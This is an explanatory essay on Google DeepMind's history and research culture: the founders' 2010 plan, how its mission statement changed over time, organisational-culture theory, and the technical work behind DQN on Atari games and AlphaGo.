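# Google DeepMind's Research Culture and Its Founding Mission of Solving Scientific Problems

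## What DeepMind is and how an organisation acquires a culture

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, headquartered in London. Its staff build Gemini, the general-purpose AI models behind Google's chatbot and parts of its search engine. They also do scientific research, most famously on the shapes of proteins. The lab took its present form in April 2023, when Google merged two research groups it already owned. One, Google Brain, had started inside the company in 2011. According to Google DeepMind's website, Google Brain's researchers invented the Transformer, the design underlying almost all large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. The other was DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014.

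Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and then apply it to large problems in science and medicine. Hassabis led the lab for sixteen years. He had been a chess prodigy and a teenage games programmer before he studied at Cambridge and took a doctorate in neuroscience, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the fullest history of the company so far.

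| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2014 | Google buys the company |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement, in the blind test known as CASP |
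| 2021 | Alphabet, Google's parent company, launches Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company under Hassabis |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind |
| 2024 | Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper share the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the American biochemist David Baker |
| 2026 | Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind in August, and Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over the running of the lab |

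### What scholars mean by culture

Hassabis told employees in August 2026 that they had built "a unique culture" that had "served us very well". He said this in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a pair of messages in which he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the change of leadership. Hassabis did not describe the culture, and the word can mean almost anything.

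Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of his career trying to define organisational culture more precisely. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) defines a culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it learns to survive in its surroundings and hold together internally. Members teach these assumptions to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel, because the assumptions have worked well enough to be considered valid. By this definition, a group needs a shared history before it can have a culture, and an organisation whose members come and go quickly may never develop one. A large organisation can also contain several cultures, some of them in conflict.

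Schein separated three levels of organisational culture. Visible practices, which he called artifacts, include the office layout, the way people address one another, the products and the published statements. A visitor sees them at once but can easily misread them. Stated values are the reasons members give for how they work. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that members no longer discuss them. Many began as values that seemed to succeed for years. Two groups can therefore agree on values but later come into conflict because their assumptions differ, which Schein thought was common in mergers and acquisitions.

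One of Schein's cases bears some resemblance to DeepMind. The "Multi Company", a century-old European chemical firm, had always owed its success to research. Its people believed that truth and good ideas came from scientific research and that their mission was to improve the world through science and "important" products. They put accuracy ahead of speed. Schein expected trouble because the firm's future might depend on marketing, manufacturing and quick decisions, yet its managers still treated research and development as beyond criticism.

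Leaders embed assumptions mostly through what they do. Schein's primary mechanisms are what leaders pay attention to, measure and control; how they react to crises; whom they hire, promote and push out; how they hand out rewards and status; and the example they set. Later editions of his textbook add how they allocate scarce resources, which in a research lab means money, staff and computing power. Mission statements, company stories and the design of buildings are secondary mechanisms that reinforce the primary ones.

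Founders have more scope than anyone else to use these mechanisms. They arrive with a theory of how to succeed, drawn from their own experience, and choose the first employees. Their position also lets them insist on aims that make little economic sense in the short run, which a hired manager would have to justify. But Schein (1983) argued in *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* that a founder's belief enters the culture only if the group tries it and finds that it works. One of the three founders he described in detail left so much to his managers that each of his businesses developed its own culture.

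Another of the three, a manufacturer, officially supported marketing, and all his company's messages stressed commitment to customers. His engineers had guessed correctly what customers wanted in the early years, and they came to assume that they always would. The commitment to customers was sincere, but when the market changed, this assumption kept parts of the company from taking in the complaints.

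Schein thought that an outsider who succeeds a founder and brings new assumptions usually fails against a strong founding culture. He believed change worked best through "hybrids", insiders who keep the core assumptions and add new ones that the organisation has come to need. Judging by his 13 years at the lab and his responsibility for Google's AI architecture, Kavukcuoglu is a successor of this type. Schein based his scheme on about a dozen entrepreneurs he had watched over several decades, some of them as a consultant. He had no comparison group, so the scheme is more useful as a guide to where to look than as a tested theory.

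### Founder imprinting and the Stanford study

Sociologists use the term "imprinting" for the lasting effect of choices made at the start of an organisation, and they usually trace the idea to Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*. Stinchcombe wanted to explain why, across whole industries, organisations of one type tend to appear in the same period and take a form that suits the labour, technology and institutions of the time, and why many keep that form for decades. He suggested that a form may last because it remains efficient, because tradition and vested interests protect it, or because no competitor forces a change. He focused more on the era of founding than on the founder's character, and later researchers applied the idea to individual founders.

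Both versions could apply to DeepMind. Digitopoly's *Book review* of Mallaby favours the personal one. The reviewer thinks the company's mission and form are explained by Hassabis's scientific goals, which he brought from neuroscience, his limited taste for the slow pace of academic laboratories, and his ease in a games start-up.

The most systematic test of founder imprinting is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes how the researchers began in 1994 with a list of 676 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, in fields from software and semiconductors to medical technology. They wrote to 250, and 109 agreed to take part. Two further rounds brought the number to 173. Nearly all the firms were at most ten years old, so that a founder could still remember how the firm began.

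Interviewers asked each founder whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. The researchers coded the answers on three dimensions: what would keep employees attached to the firm, what the firm would select them for, and what would coordinate their work. Of 36 possible combinations, five stood out. The last column shows how many founders held each model, among the 156 firms with full information in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006). The other 70 founders had a different mixture in mind.

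| Model | Attachment through | Selection for | Coordination through | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and shared culture | 49 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | Emotional bond with the firm | Cultural fit | Peers and shared culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 |
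| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 |

About half of the firms had changed model between the founder's account and the chief executive's. Their hazard of failure, the rate at which surviving firms went under, was three times that of firms that had kept their model, after the researchers controlled for industry, revenue, venture funding and other factors. Hiring an outside chief executive had no appreciable effect on failure, but it slowed the growth of market value among firms that had gone public. Baron and colleagues found that changing model also increased staff turnover, which hurt later performance. The departures seemed to be concentrated among the most senior employees, which the researchers interpreted as disenchantment among the old guard.

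These results are tentative, and Baron and colleagues call them suggestive. The failure analysis rests on 28 failures among 154 firms. Founders were recalling their intentions years afterwards. The researchers also did not know exactly when each model had changed, so in the turnover study a firm may have changed its model because people were already leaving.

DeepMind, a London company founded later, was not in the sample. It looks most like the star model, which Baron and colleagues compare to academic science, because it recruited promising scientists and gave them room to work. They expected that model to become contentious as a firm grew, because the early stars would depend increasingly on everyone else. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who summarised the project for Stanford's business school, that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better at scale, and that moving to them from a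 star or commitment model is dangerous. The figure for failure does not apply to DeepMind after 2014, because Hannan and colleagues excluded wholly owned subsidiaries and unhappiness among researchers would not bankrupt a unit of Google. The finding on turnover applies more easily, since scientists can leave a subsidiary as readily as a start-up.

### Two uses of a benchmark

Schein put measurement among the primary mechanisms because people learn what matters from what their leaders measure. AI researchers measure systems with benchmarks, which are fixed tests whose scores can be compared. DeepMind has used benchmarks for two quite different purposes.

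A lab may choose a test to find out whether it has solved a problem. To find out whether one method could learn many tasks, DeepMind had its early program DQN learn 49 Atari video games from scratch, with only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. DQN used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to earn a higher reward. After the success in Go, the researchers moved to harder games, and in 2019 their program AlphaStar beat a top professional at StarCraft II. CASP served a similar purpose for proteins, with the added safeguard that outside scientists ran the test and kept the answers hidden. A lab that uses tests this way can decide that a question is closed and move its people to other work.

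Companies also compete for the top place in public rankings of general-purpose models, which customers and investors can see. On LMArena, for instance, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks models by these votes. Outsiders set the terms of this competition, and it has no end because a rival's next release can take the lead within weeks. Staff and computing power committed to it are hard to move to other work.

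The two uses overlap in practice. The 2016 Go match was both a scientific test and very good publicity, and builders can learn something useful from their model's place in a ranking. The uses differ in who chooses the test and whether the testing can ever end.

### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

Schein's distinctions suggest three questions about each episode in the lab's history: what its leaders said the lab was for, where its people and money went, and which prevailed when its purpose conflicted with its competitive position. Stating a purpose is easier than committing people and money to it. Conflicts are usually the most revealing, because leaders then have to give up something they claim to value.

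The messages of August 2026 show why readers can learn little about a lab's priorities from statements alone. Hassabis wrote that he had always believed "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health". Pichai's evidence of progress included more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app and more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, Google's freely downloadable models. Hassabis also cited the Gemini figure. Both men may have been sincere, but a reader still could not tell which aim had priority in using the lab's computers.

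Much of the record comes from people with a stake in how the lab is seen. Google DeepMind's own history lists its successes, so it is useful for dates and for showing what the company wants people to remember. Reporters frame events differently. Pichai wrote of "strong momentum" at the lab, while Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the same reorganisation alongside delays to models and a string of prominent departures. For a few episodes, there is evidence that the lab did not control, such as a regulator's findings on its use of hospital records.

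Mallaby's book falls between the inside and outside accounts. He spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis. He also drew on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, on Ilya Sutskever, who was a leading scientist at the rival company OpenAI, and on Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who now fears what AI may do. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a very good history of DeepMind" and credits Mallaby with recording the drawbacks of Hassabis's preference for science over engineering, including his disdain for OpenAI's methods. Some of the interviews also took place close to the events, with Hassabis discussing the threat from ChatGPT within months of its release, before anyone knew how the contest would go.

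Thirty hours of access to Hassabis give his memories, and his explanations of his own motives, more weight than any critic's interview can have. A founder who has since won a Nobel Prize can easily make an indirect path sound planned. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", a line that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That may well be true, but Hassabis is the chief source for this judgement of his motives, and it cannot establish what Google paid the lab to do.

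The LessWrong reviewer found little on why DeepMind turned down Elon Musk's offer to buy it. Digitopoly's reviewer wanted more on how discoveries passed into Google's services, where a research mission and a commercial one would meet most often.

The Stanford researchers faced the same difficulty with founders' memories and partially checked them by comparing the remembered blueprints with an independent measure, the amount of administration in each firm at the time of the study. The founders' recollections predicted it, while the current chief executives' descriptions of the present did not. That would be odd if people were simply fitting their stories to the facts around them. A comparable check for DeepMind is to compare what Hassabis told Mallaby with contracts, staffing, publications and the testimony of people who left.

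## The founding plan of 2010

### The three founders

Hassabis and Suleyman had been friends since their youth in London. Hassabis met Legg later, at University College London (UCL), where Hassabis was studying neuroscience and Legg held a research post. Hassabis refused several requests for an interview for Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), which traces the company's beginnings. Hodson relied on 25 other people, most of them anonymous, so the article is a useful check on Mallaby's book.

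Hassabis learned chess at four, and at 13 he was the second-best player in the world for his age. He finished school two years early and joined the games studio Bullfrog, where he wrote *Theme Park*, an amusement park simulation that sold 15 million copies. After Cambridge he started his own studio, Elixir, and focused on *Republic: The Revolution*, a political simulation that proved too intricate to build as planned. Elixir released a smaller version to lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis closed the studio in 2005, then began his doctorate. One of his papers showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests a link between memory and imagination.

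Hassabis presents all this as preparation. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published, he said he had tried to reuse every experience for one aim he had held for more than 30 years. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis "had a plan" at 20, and believes he founded Elixir simply to learn management. Hassabis was certainly interested in AI by 1997, when he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. But seven years is a long time to spend learning management, and Elixir looks more like a games company that failed.

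Legg, a New Zealander, brought a theory of what they were trying to build. His doctoral supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence*, a notice for one of Legg's seminars. In his thesis, Legg defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it can expect to earn, summed across every environment that a computer could generate. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The definition is still useful because it measures intelligence across a wide range of tasks and doesn't cap it at the human level.

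Legg also worried about what such a machine might do, though he still wanted to build it. His work won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, whose researchers shared his fear that an AI more capable than people could escape their control.

Suleyman's experience was in social policy. He left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, then worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, the mayor of London. He later helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that brought many parties together to work on complex social problems, and his clients included the United Nations and the Dutch government. *About Deep Mind*, a 2016 company page, gives these details and mentions no work on AI before 2010. Suleyman was DeepMind's chief product officer until the sale to Google.

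### The first investors

Britain had few venture capitalists in 2010, and Hassabis recalled at Stanford that the plan confused those he approached. He and Legg also looked for money in California. That August both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Hassabis proposed an approach to AGI based on neuroscience. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence".

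Hodson calls Hassabis's lecture an alibi. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to Millicosm's review of Mallaby. Thiel already believed in the Singularity, the moment when machines begin to improve themselves at great speed, and had told the previous year's summit that his greatest fear was that it would take too long to arrive.

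Hodson dates the founding to 15 November 2010. The *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* at Companies House, the official British company register, shows that a company named Friars 2022 Limited took the DeepMind name that day. December filings record the appointments of Hassabis as a director and Suleyman as company secretary.

Hodson reports that DeepMind first raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Hassabis remembers raising "a couple of million dollars", which is roughly consistent, and says the founders took no salary. Other well-known backers came later, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He corrected a post headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

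Thiel provided 70% of the initial funding as a bet on AGI itself. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, he liked the company partly because so few others believed in it, and he had stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis had a backup business model in which the company would design games to pay for research. He disliked the time fundraising took from science, which helps explain why he was willing to sell the company.

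DeepMind was founded as a company, although a university might have seemed a more natural home for fundamental research. In the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis Interview* (2024), Hassabis said his inspiration was Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. He argued that new sciences need many computers and asked "why not tap into private sector" money to pay for them. He thought ownership made no difference as long as the scientists were rigorous and pursued big questions. However, Bell Labs depended on the profits of a telephone monopoly, and DeepMind had no comparable backer in 2010.

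### The argument behind the plan

Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the business plan had two steps, to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". According to Barrington in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, the founders believed that society faced an "ingenuity gap" between the complexity of its problems and the limits of the human brain, and the original plan proposed AGI as "the solution to this problem".

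The plan can work only if important problems have become too much for the people working on them, a general tool does better than separate attempts on each problem, and someone can build that tool soon enough to matter. Most of the founders' replies to objections come from Hassabis, and most date from years later, when he knew more about how the plan had turned out.

In the Financial Times article *The mind in the machine* (2017), Hassabis argued that climate, national economies and Alzheimer's disease are such complex systems that even the best experts struggle to master the details they would need for a breakthrough. He has also cited fundamental physics, where he sees little progress on the deepest questions in more than fifty years.

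Many such problems have causes that more intelligence would not remove. A government may know how to make banks safer and still fail to agree on who should pay. Similarly, DeepMind researchers published a system in 2018 for detecting eye diseases that threaten sight, but seven years later no one had deployed it, according to Barrington's summary of Mallaby, who attributes the delay partly to mistaken worries about privacy and to sensational press coverage.

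Hassabis hopes to reduce delays in the laboratory by simulating a living cell. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he describes a twenty-year-old dream of a simulation so accurate that biologists could run most of their experiments on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster, and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. This would not solve the problem of persuading hospitals to change their procedures. Suleyman had the most experience of that kind of problem among the founders, and he later led DeepMind's work in hospitals.

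Hassabis was interested in too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a general tool that would help experts in every field move faster. The theoretical objection to such a tool is the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other, because whatever it gains on some problems it loses on the rest.

Hassabis accepts the theorem but doubts it matters much in practice. He says most things in nature have a stable structure because they evolved or survived over time, and a neural network may be able to learn that structure. Scientists do not face a random selection from all possible problems. He adds that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people used them to invent the scientific method and build jets. His reply shows that a very general learner can exist, but it leaves open whether building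 one is the quickest way to solve any particular problem.

A harder practical objection is that AlphaFold, DeepMind's most celebrated contribution to science, did not require AGI. It is a specialised program that learned from about 150,000 protein structures, which biologists had worked out over decades. Hassabis looks for three features when he judges whether a problem suits current AI: a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to optimise. A specialised program can do very well on such problems.

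His defence is that the methods carried over. AlphaGo had learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those, and he saw protein folding as a similar search through an even larger space. This is a better argument for a broad research programme than for building a general machine first. General-purpose systems have since strengthened his case, at least in mathematics. A version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and such models have gone well beyond school competitions since then.

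Even a very capable general tool needs someone to choose the question. Hassabis calls this the hardest part of science, and in both 2024 and 2026 he said that AI systems could not yet do it. He expects human scientists to choose the questions for now, perhaps in smaller teams, while AI does much of the routine work. By his definition, an AGI would also have to come up with new hypotheses.

AGI was an unfashionable goal in 2010, and Hassabis used his summit lecture to explain why earlier attempts had failed. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, but he considered the mind too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed learning from the brain's general methods instead. For example, studies suggested that the brain replays experiences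 during sleep and extracts general principles from them, and a program could do something similar.

Hodson thought that Hassabis might have been more confident than the evidence justified, because scientists still knew very little for certain about how the brain works. In 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate. Hassabis has never claimed that neuroscience provides a complete blueprint. His most durable argument is that the brain is an "existence proof" that general intelligence is possible, because people have it. But this does not show when anyone will build a machine that has it. People knew from birds that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

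Hassabis himself had doubts about the date. When an early program could not win a point at the video game Pong and money was running out, he wondered whether the founders had started ten or twenty years too soon. Progress since then has been faster than most experts expected, but much of it came from the large language models behind today's general-purpose systems, which owe more to vast quantities of text and computing power than to studies of the brain. The LessWrong reviewer argues that DeepMind underestimated the value of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. Hassabis now has "no doubt" that large language models will form the backbone of any AGI, though he would not be surprised if it also needed a few more breakthroughs.

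Because the plan was to build AGI first and then use it to help with everything else, almost any improvement in general-purpose AI counts as progress towards curing a disease or understanding time, which the founders may not have intended. The plan does not specify how much scientific work the lab should do before AGI arrives, so the lab's leaders could assign nearly all their staff to a commercial chatbot and still be following it. The plan also assumes that the people who build AGI will be free to decide how it is used, which is one reason the founders asked Google for safeguards in 2014.

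### What "everything else" meant

Hassabis said at Stanford that he had meant "the big questions in science, all of them", and that he was thinking specifically of science and medicine. The evidence from before 2015 only partly supports his account.

The earliest evidence of the idea concerns social problems. According to Hodson, Hassabis told Suleyman while still at school that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems, and *Republic* was an attempt to put one into a game. Barrington gives similar examples of the problems behind the business plan: a financial system that had collapsed in 2008 and a growing population that needed food.

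In public the founders talked mainly about their method and their likely products. In August 2010 Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library, in *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, that he had studied neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain". On an early version of its website, the company promised "general-purpose learning algorithms" and named mobile social gaming as the first commercial use, according to CNN Money's *Google buys artificial intelligence* (2014). By the time of the sale, the list of uses had grown to simulations, e-commerce and games, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014). A week later Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) gave the same list and suggested that the purchase could improve Google's search results.

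Hassabis mentioned disease by name in December 2014, eleven months after the sale, when he told MIT Technology Review in *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014) that AI would "really accelerate progress in solving disease" and other slow-moving problems. International Business Times' *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis aims to create 'artificial intelligence scientists'* reported that in the same interview he spoke of "AI scientists" that could form and test hypotheses about diseases. He added that his researchers were still playing Atari games and were on "the first rungs of the ladder".

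An earlier mention may well exist, since little of what the founders told investors is public. A start-up also has good reasons to advertise games to its customers rather than an interest in the nature of time. Hodson writes that DeepMind had "always planned" to use AI in health care, though the article cites no early document. It is quite possible that Hassabis remembers his private intentions correctly. But in the available record, the public commitment to medicine dates from after Google began funding the company, and his promise to cure *all* disease came later still.

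Science and medicine are also separate aims, and Hassabis seems to care more about science. When asked at Stanford about the big questions, he began with time and the nature of reality. Mallaby describes his lifelong attempt to answer "the screaming mystery" of why anything exists and how consciousness arises, questions whose answers would not cure any disease.

Mallaby also reports that Hassabis recognised himself in the hero of *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a boy responsible for the survival of humanity. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that anyone can be both a saviour of this kind and a pure scientist, and thinks Hassabis is making a mistake by trying. A founder with both ambitions could sincerely describe "everything else" differently to different audiences.

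### How the mission statement changed

The official wording has varied more than Hassabis's accounts of it suggest. In October 2014, the mission on DeepMind's website was just "Solve Intelligence". The page no longer included the second step and mentioned no scientific or medical purpose.

By October 2016 DeepMind was again stating a purpose for its work. Its mission was to "push the boundaries of AI" by developing programs that could "learn to solve any complex problem without needing to be taught how". It expected these programs to help people understand the mysteries of the universe and deal with urgent practical problems such as climate change and health care. DeepMind had replaced "everything else" with specific examples, which were easier to understand and to hold the company to. Suleyman had launched its health division that February.

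In his December 2019 anniversary post, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019), Hassabis wrote that the mission was to "unlock answers to the world’s biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The new wording put the purpose before the method, reversing the order of the founding phrase, and added *understanding* intelligence to building it. It also dropped the promise to "solve" anything and the references to climate and health care, which made the mission more like that of a university science department.

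He also wrote that this had been the mission since the company began. Only nine months earlier, Hodson had reported that the mission statement was still the original, to solve intelligence and then everything else. The two versions are compatible in spirit, but the 2019 wording differs from that of 2010.

The post shows how much else the lab was doing by then. Hassabis listed work on protein shapes and on predicting when patients would deteriorate, but also on self-driving cars, the value of Google's wind energy and Play Store app recommendations. He also announced that Suleyman, who had led much of the applied work, was leaving for another role at Google.

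An undated curriculum vitae on Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* page gives another version of the mission, in which DeepMind "aims to advance science and benefit humanity". This version names science again and adds a general public benefit. The present mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", keeps the benefit but no longer mentions science or the aim of understanding or solving intelligence. It adds the word "responsibly", which reflects the concern about dangerous AI that Legg had brought to the company at the start.

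Further down the page, Google DeepMind still lists science first among the things its technologies could do, ahead of transforming work and serving diverse communities. The broader wording fairly describes a lab that makes consumer products as well as scientific tools, but it is a weaker guide to priorities than "solve intelligence," which describes something researchers could one day finish before turning to other problems. A company can go on building AI for as long as anyone will pay for it.

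Hassabis seems to miss the lab's founding words. He told a Stanford audience that the lab might go back to exactly those words, and in the same answer he said that "everything else" had become much broader than science and medicine. Stanford published the conversation in June 2026, two months before he stopped running the lab.

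## Atari and Go: how the lab organised its research

The founders' plan left open what the lab should work on first. DeepMind spent much of its first six years teaching programs to play games, which seems like an indirect way to start working on science and medicine.

Hassabis defended the choice of games at length in a lecture that the University of Oxford (2016) recorded two weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. A learning program needs a great deal of experience, and a game can supply as much as the researchers' computers can run, which mattered to a small company with no data of its own. Researchers can also run thousands of copies at once and use the score to check whether today's version is better than yesterday's. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis added that games are self-contained and that people designed them to challenge other people.

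He also wanted tests that his own staff had not written, and the designers of the Atari games had no algorithm to test. He thought AI had suffered because researchers often devised the tests for their own algorithms and unconsciously favoured problems that suited them.

Robotics was the obvious alternative to games. Hassabis agreed with many roboticists that a thinking machine has to learn through its senses, but he preferred virtual worlds. A program inside a game can read the ball's exact position from the computer's memory, and its makers might then mistake cheating for progress. DeepMind's researchers therefore treated each program as a virtual robot that could see only the screen.

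### How the Atari program learned

Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, was the second of seven authors on its first well-known paper. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. Q is the total future reward a player can expect after taking a certain action now and playing as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. A player who knew Q for every action would simply choose the highest. DQN has to estimate it, and learns to do so in a loop:

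1. The program takes the last four frames, turns them grey and shrinks each from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving.
2. A neural network converts these pixels into an estimate of Q for each available action. The games allow between 4 and 18 actions.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to discover moves it would otherwise never try. All its actions are random at first, and about one in ten after a million frames.
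4. It stores what happened: the frames before, the action, any change in the score and the frames after. The memory holds the latest million frames.
5. It picks 32 stored moments at random and calculates a new target for each, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest estimate for any action a′ in the next situation s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less.
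6. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its old estimate and the target, then plays on.

The network learns partly from its own guesses, but each target also contains a real reward, so information about points gradually spreads back from the moment of scoring to the moves that led there. This helps with the long delay between a move and its consequences. Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games* describes that delay as the main challenge of reinforcement learning. An earlier backgammon program had needed 200,000 games against itself to overcome this problem.

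Other researchers had shown that when a neural network learned from its own guesses, the guesses could move further and further from the correct values, and most of the field had gone back to simpler methods. DeepMind's main remedy was to train on memories drawn at random. Without the random draw, the program would train on successive frames, which are almost identical. A program that currently tends to move left would also train mostly on situations at the left of the screen, which could reinforce that tendency.

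Dharshan Kumaran, a scientist at the lab, and Hassabis reported in their post *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that DQN did much worse without this technique. They called it "neurobiologically inspired" and compared it to the brain's replay of recent experience during sleep, an idea Hassabis had promoted in 2010. Mnih and colleagues, however, credited the technique to Long-Ji Lin, who had used it in robotics work published in 1993. Neuroscience may have given the team confidence in a method that engineers already had.

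The first game was Pong, and the program lost 21–0 for what Hassabis says "felt like six months, maybe it was only two months". A player pressing buttons at random loses by 20.4 points on average, so a program that never scores has learned nothing useful. When the program finally won a point, Hassabis wondered whether it was luck. Then it began to win many points, and soon whole games.

By December 2013 the team had results for seven games. The human expert had practised each for about two hours.

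| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the expert at three games and lost heavily at the three that most reward long-term strategy. The same network design and settings worked for all seven games, with one small exception, and this mattered more to a lab interested in general intelligence. The exception was Space Invaders. DQN normally processed only every fourth frame, which made the game's blinking lasers invisible, so the researchers used every third frame instead.

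In February 2015 the journal *Nature* published a larger study of 49 games. DQN outscored earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half of the 49 games, it reached over 75% of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. Hassabis told his Oxford audience that the researchers were not very good at Breakout and had not known this strategy.

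*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls the step from pixels to actions "a major achievement". A few games remained too difficult for years, and the textbook dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

### From Atari to Go

DQN mostly reacted to what was on the screen. Hassabis chose Go as the next big project because a good player also has to plan. David Silver, who led the work with Aja Huang, had been discussing the game with Hassabis since the two were students at Cambridge in the 1990s.

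In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position offers about 200 moves, compared with about 20 in chess by Hassabis's count, and the board has some 10^170 possible configurations, too many for any computer to search. Chess programs can estimate who is winning by adding up the value of the pieces, but this doesn't work in Go because every stone is worth the same. When strong players explain a move, they often say only that it felt right.

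AlphaGo's designers replaced this feeling with two neural networks. They trained a "policy network" on about 100,000 games between strong amateurs until it could predict which moves such players would make. It then improved by trial and error, playing against itself millions of times until it beat the original version in 80% of games. The improved network played another 30 million games on Google's computers. The team used one position from each game, along with the final result, to train a "value network" to estimate who was winning.

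During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. The policy network proposed a few sensible moves to search instead of all 200, and the value network estimated how good the resulting positions were, so the search could stop before the end of the game. AlphaGo also played some continuations quickly to the end and combined the results with the value network's estimates. It used these combined estimates to compare the moves available in the current position and chose the most promising one.

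The team tracked AlphaGo's progress by having versions of the program play one another around the clock. But all the versions might share a weakness that these games wouldn't reveal, so the team also periodically tested AlphaGo against outside opponents. In April 2015 it won more than 99% of its games against the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. In October it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, when Hassabis had hoped for at least one win. DeepMind then hired Fan as a consultant, and he felt that practising against AlphaGo had improved his play.

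Lee Sedol was much stronger than Fan and, by the ratings Hassabis showed at Oxford, would expect to beat him about 97% of the time. AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul in March 2016 for a million-dollar prize. More than 300 journalists had joined a video press conference beforehand. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

### What the match changed

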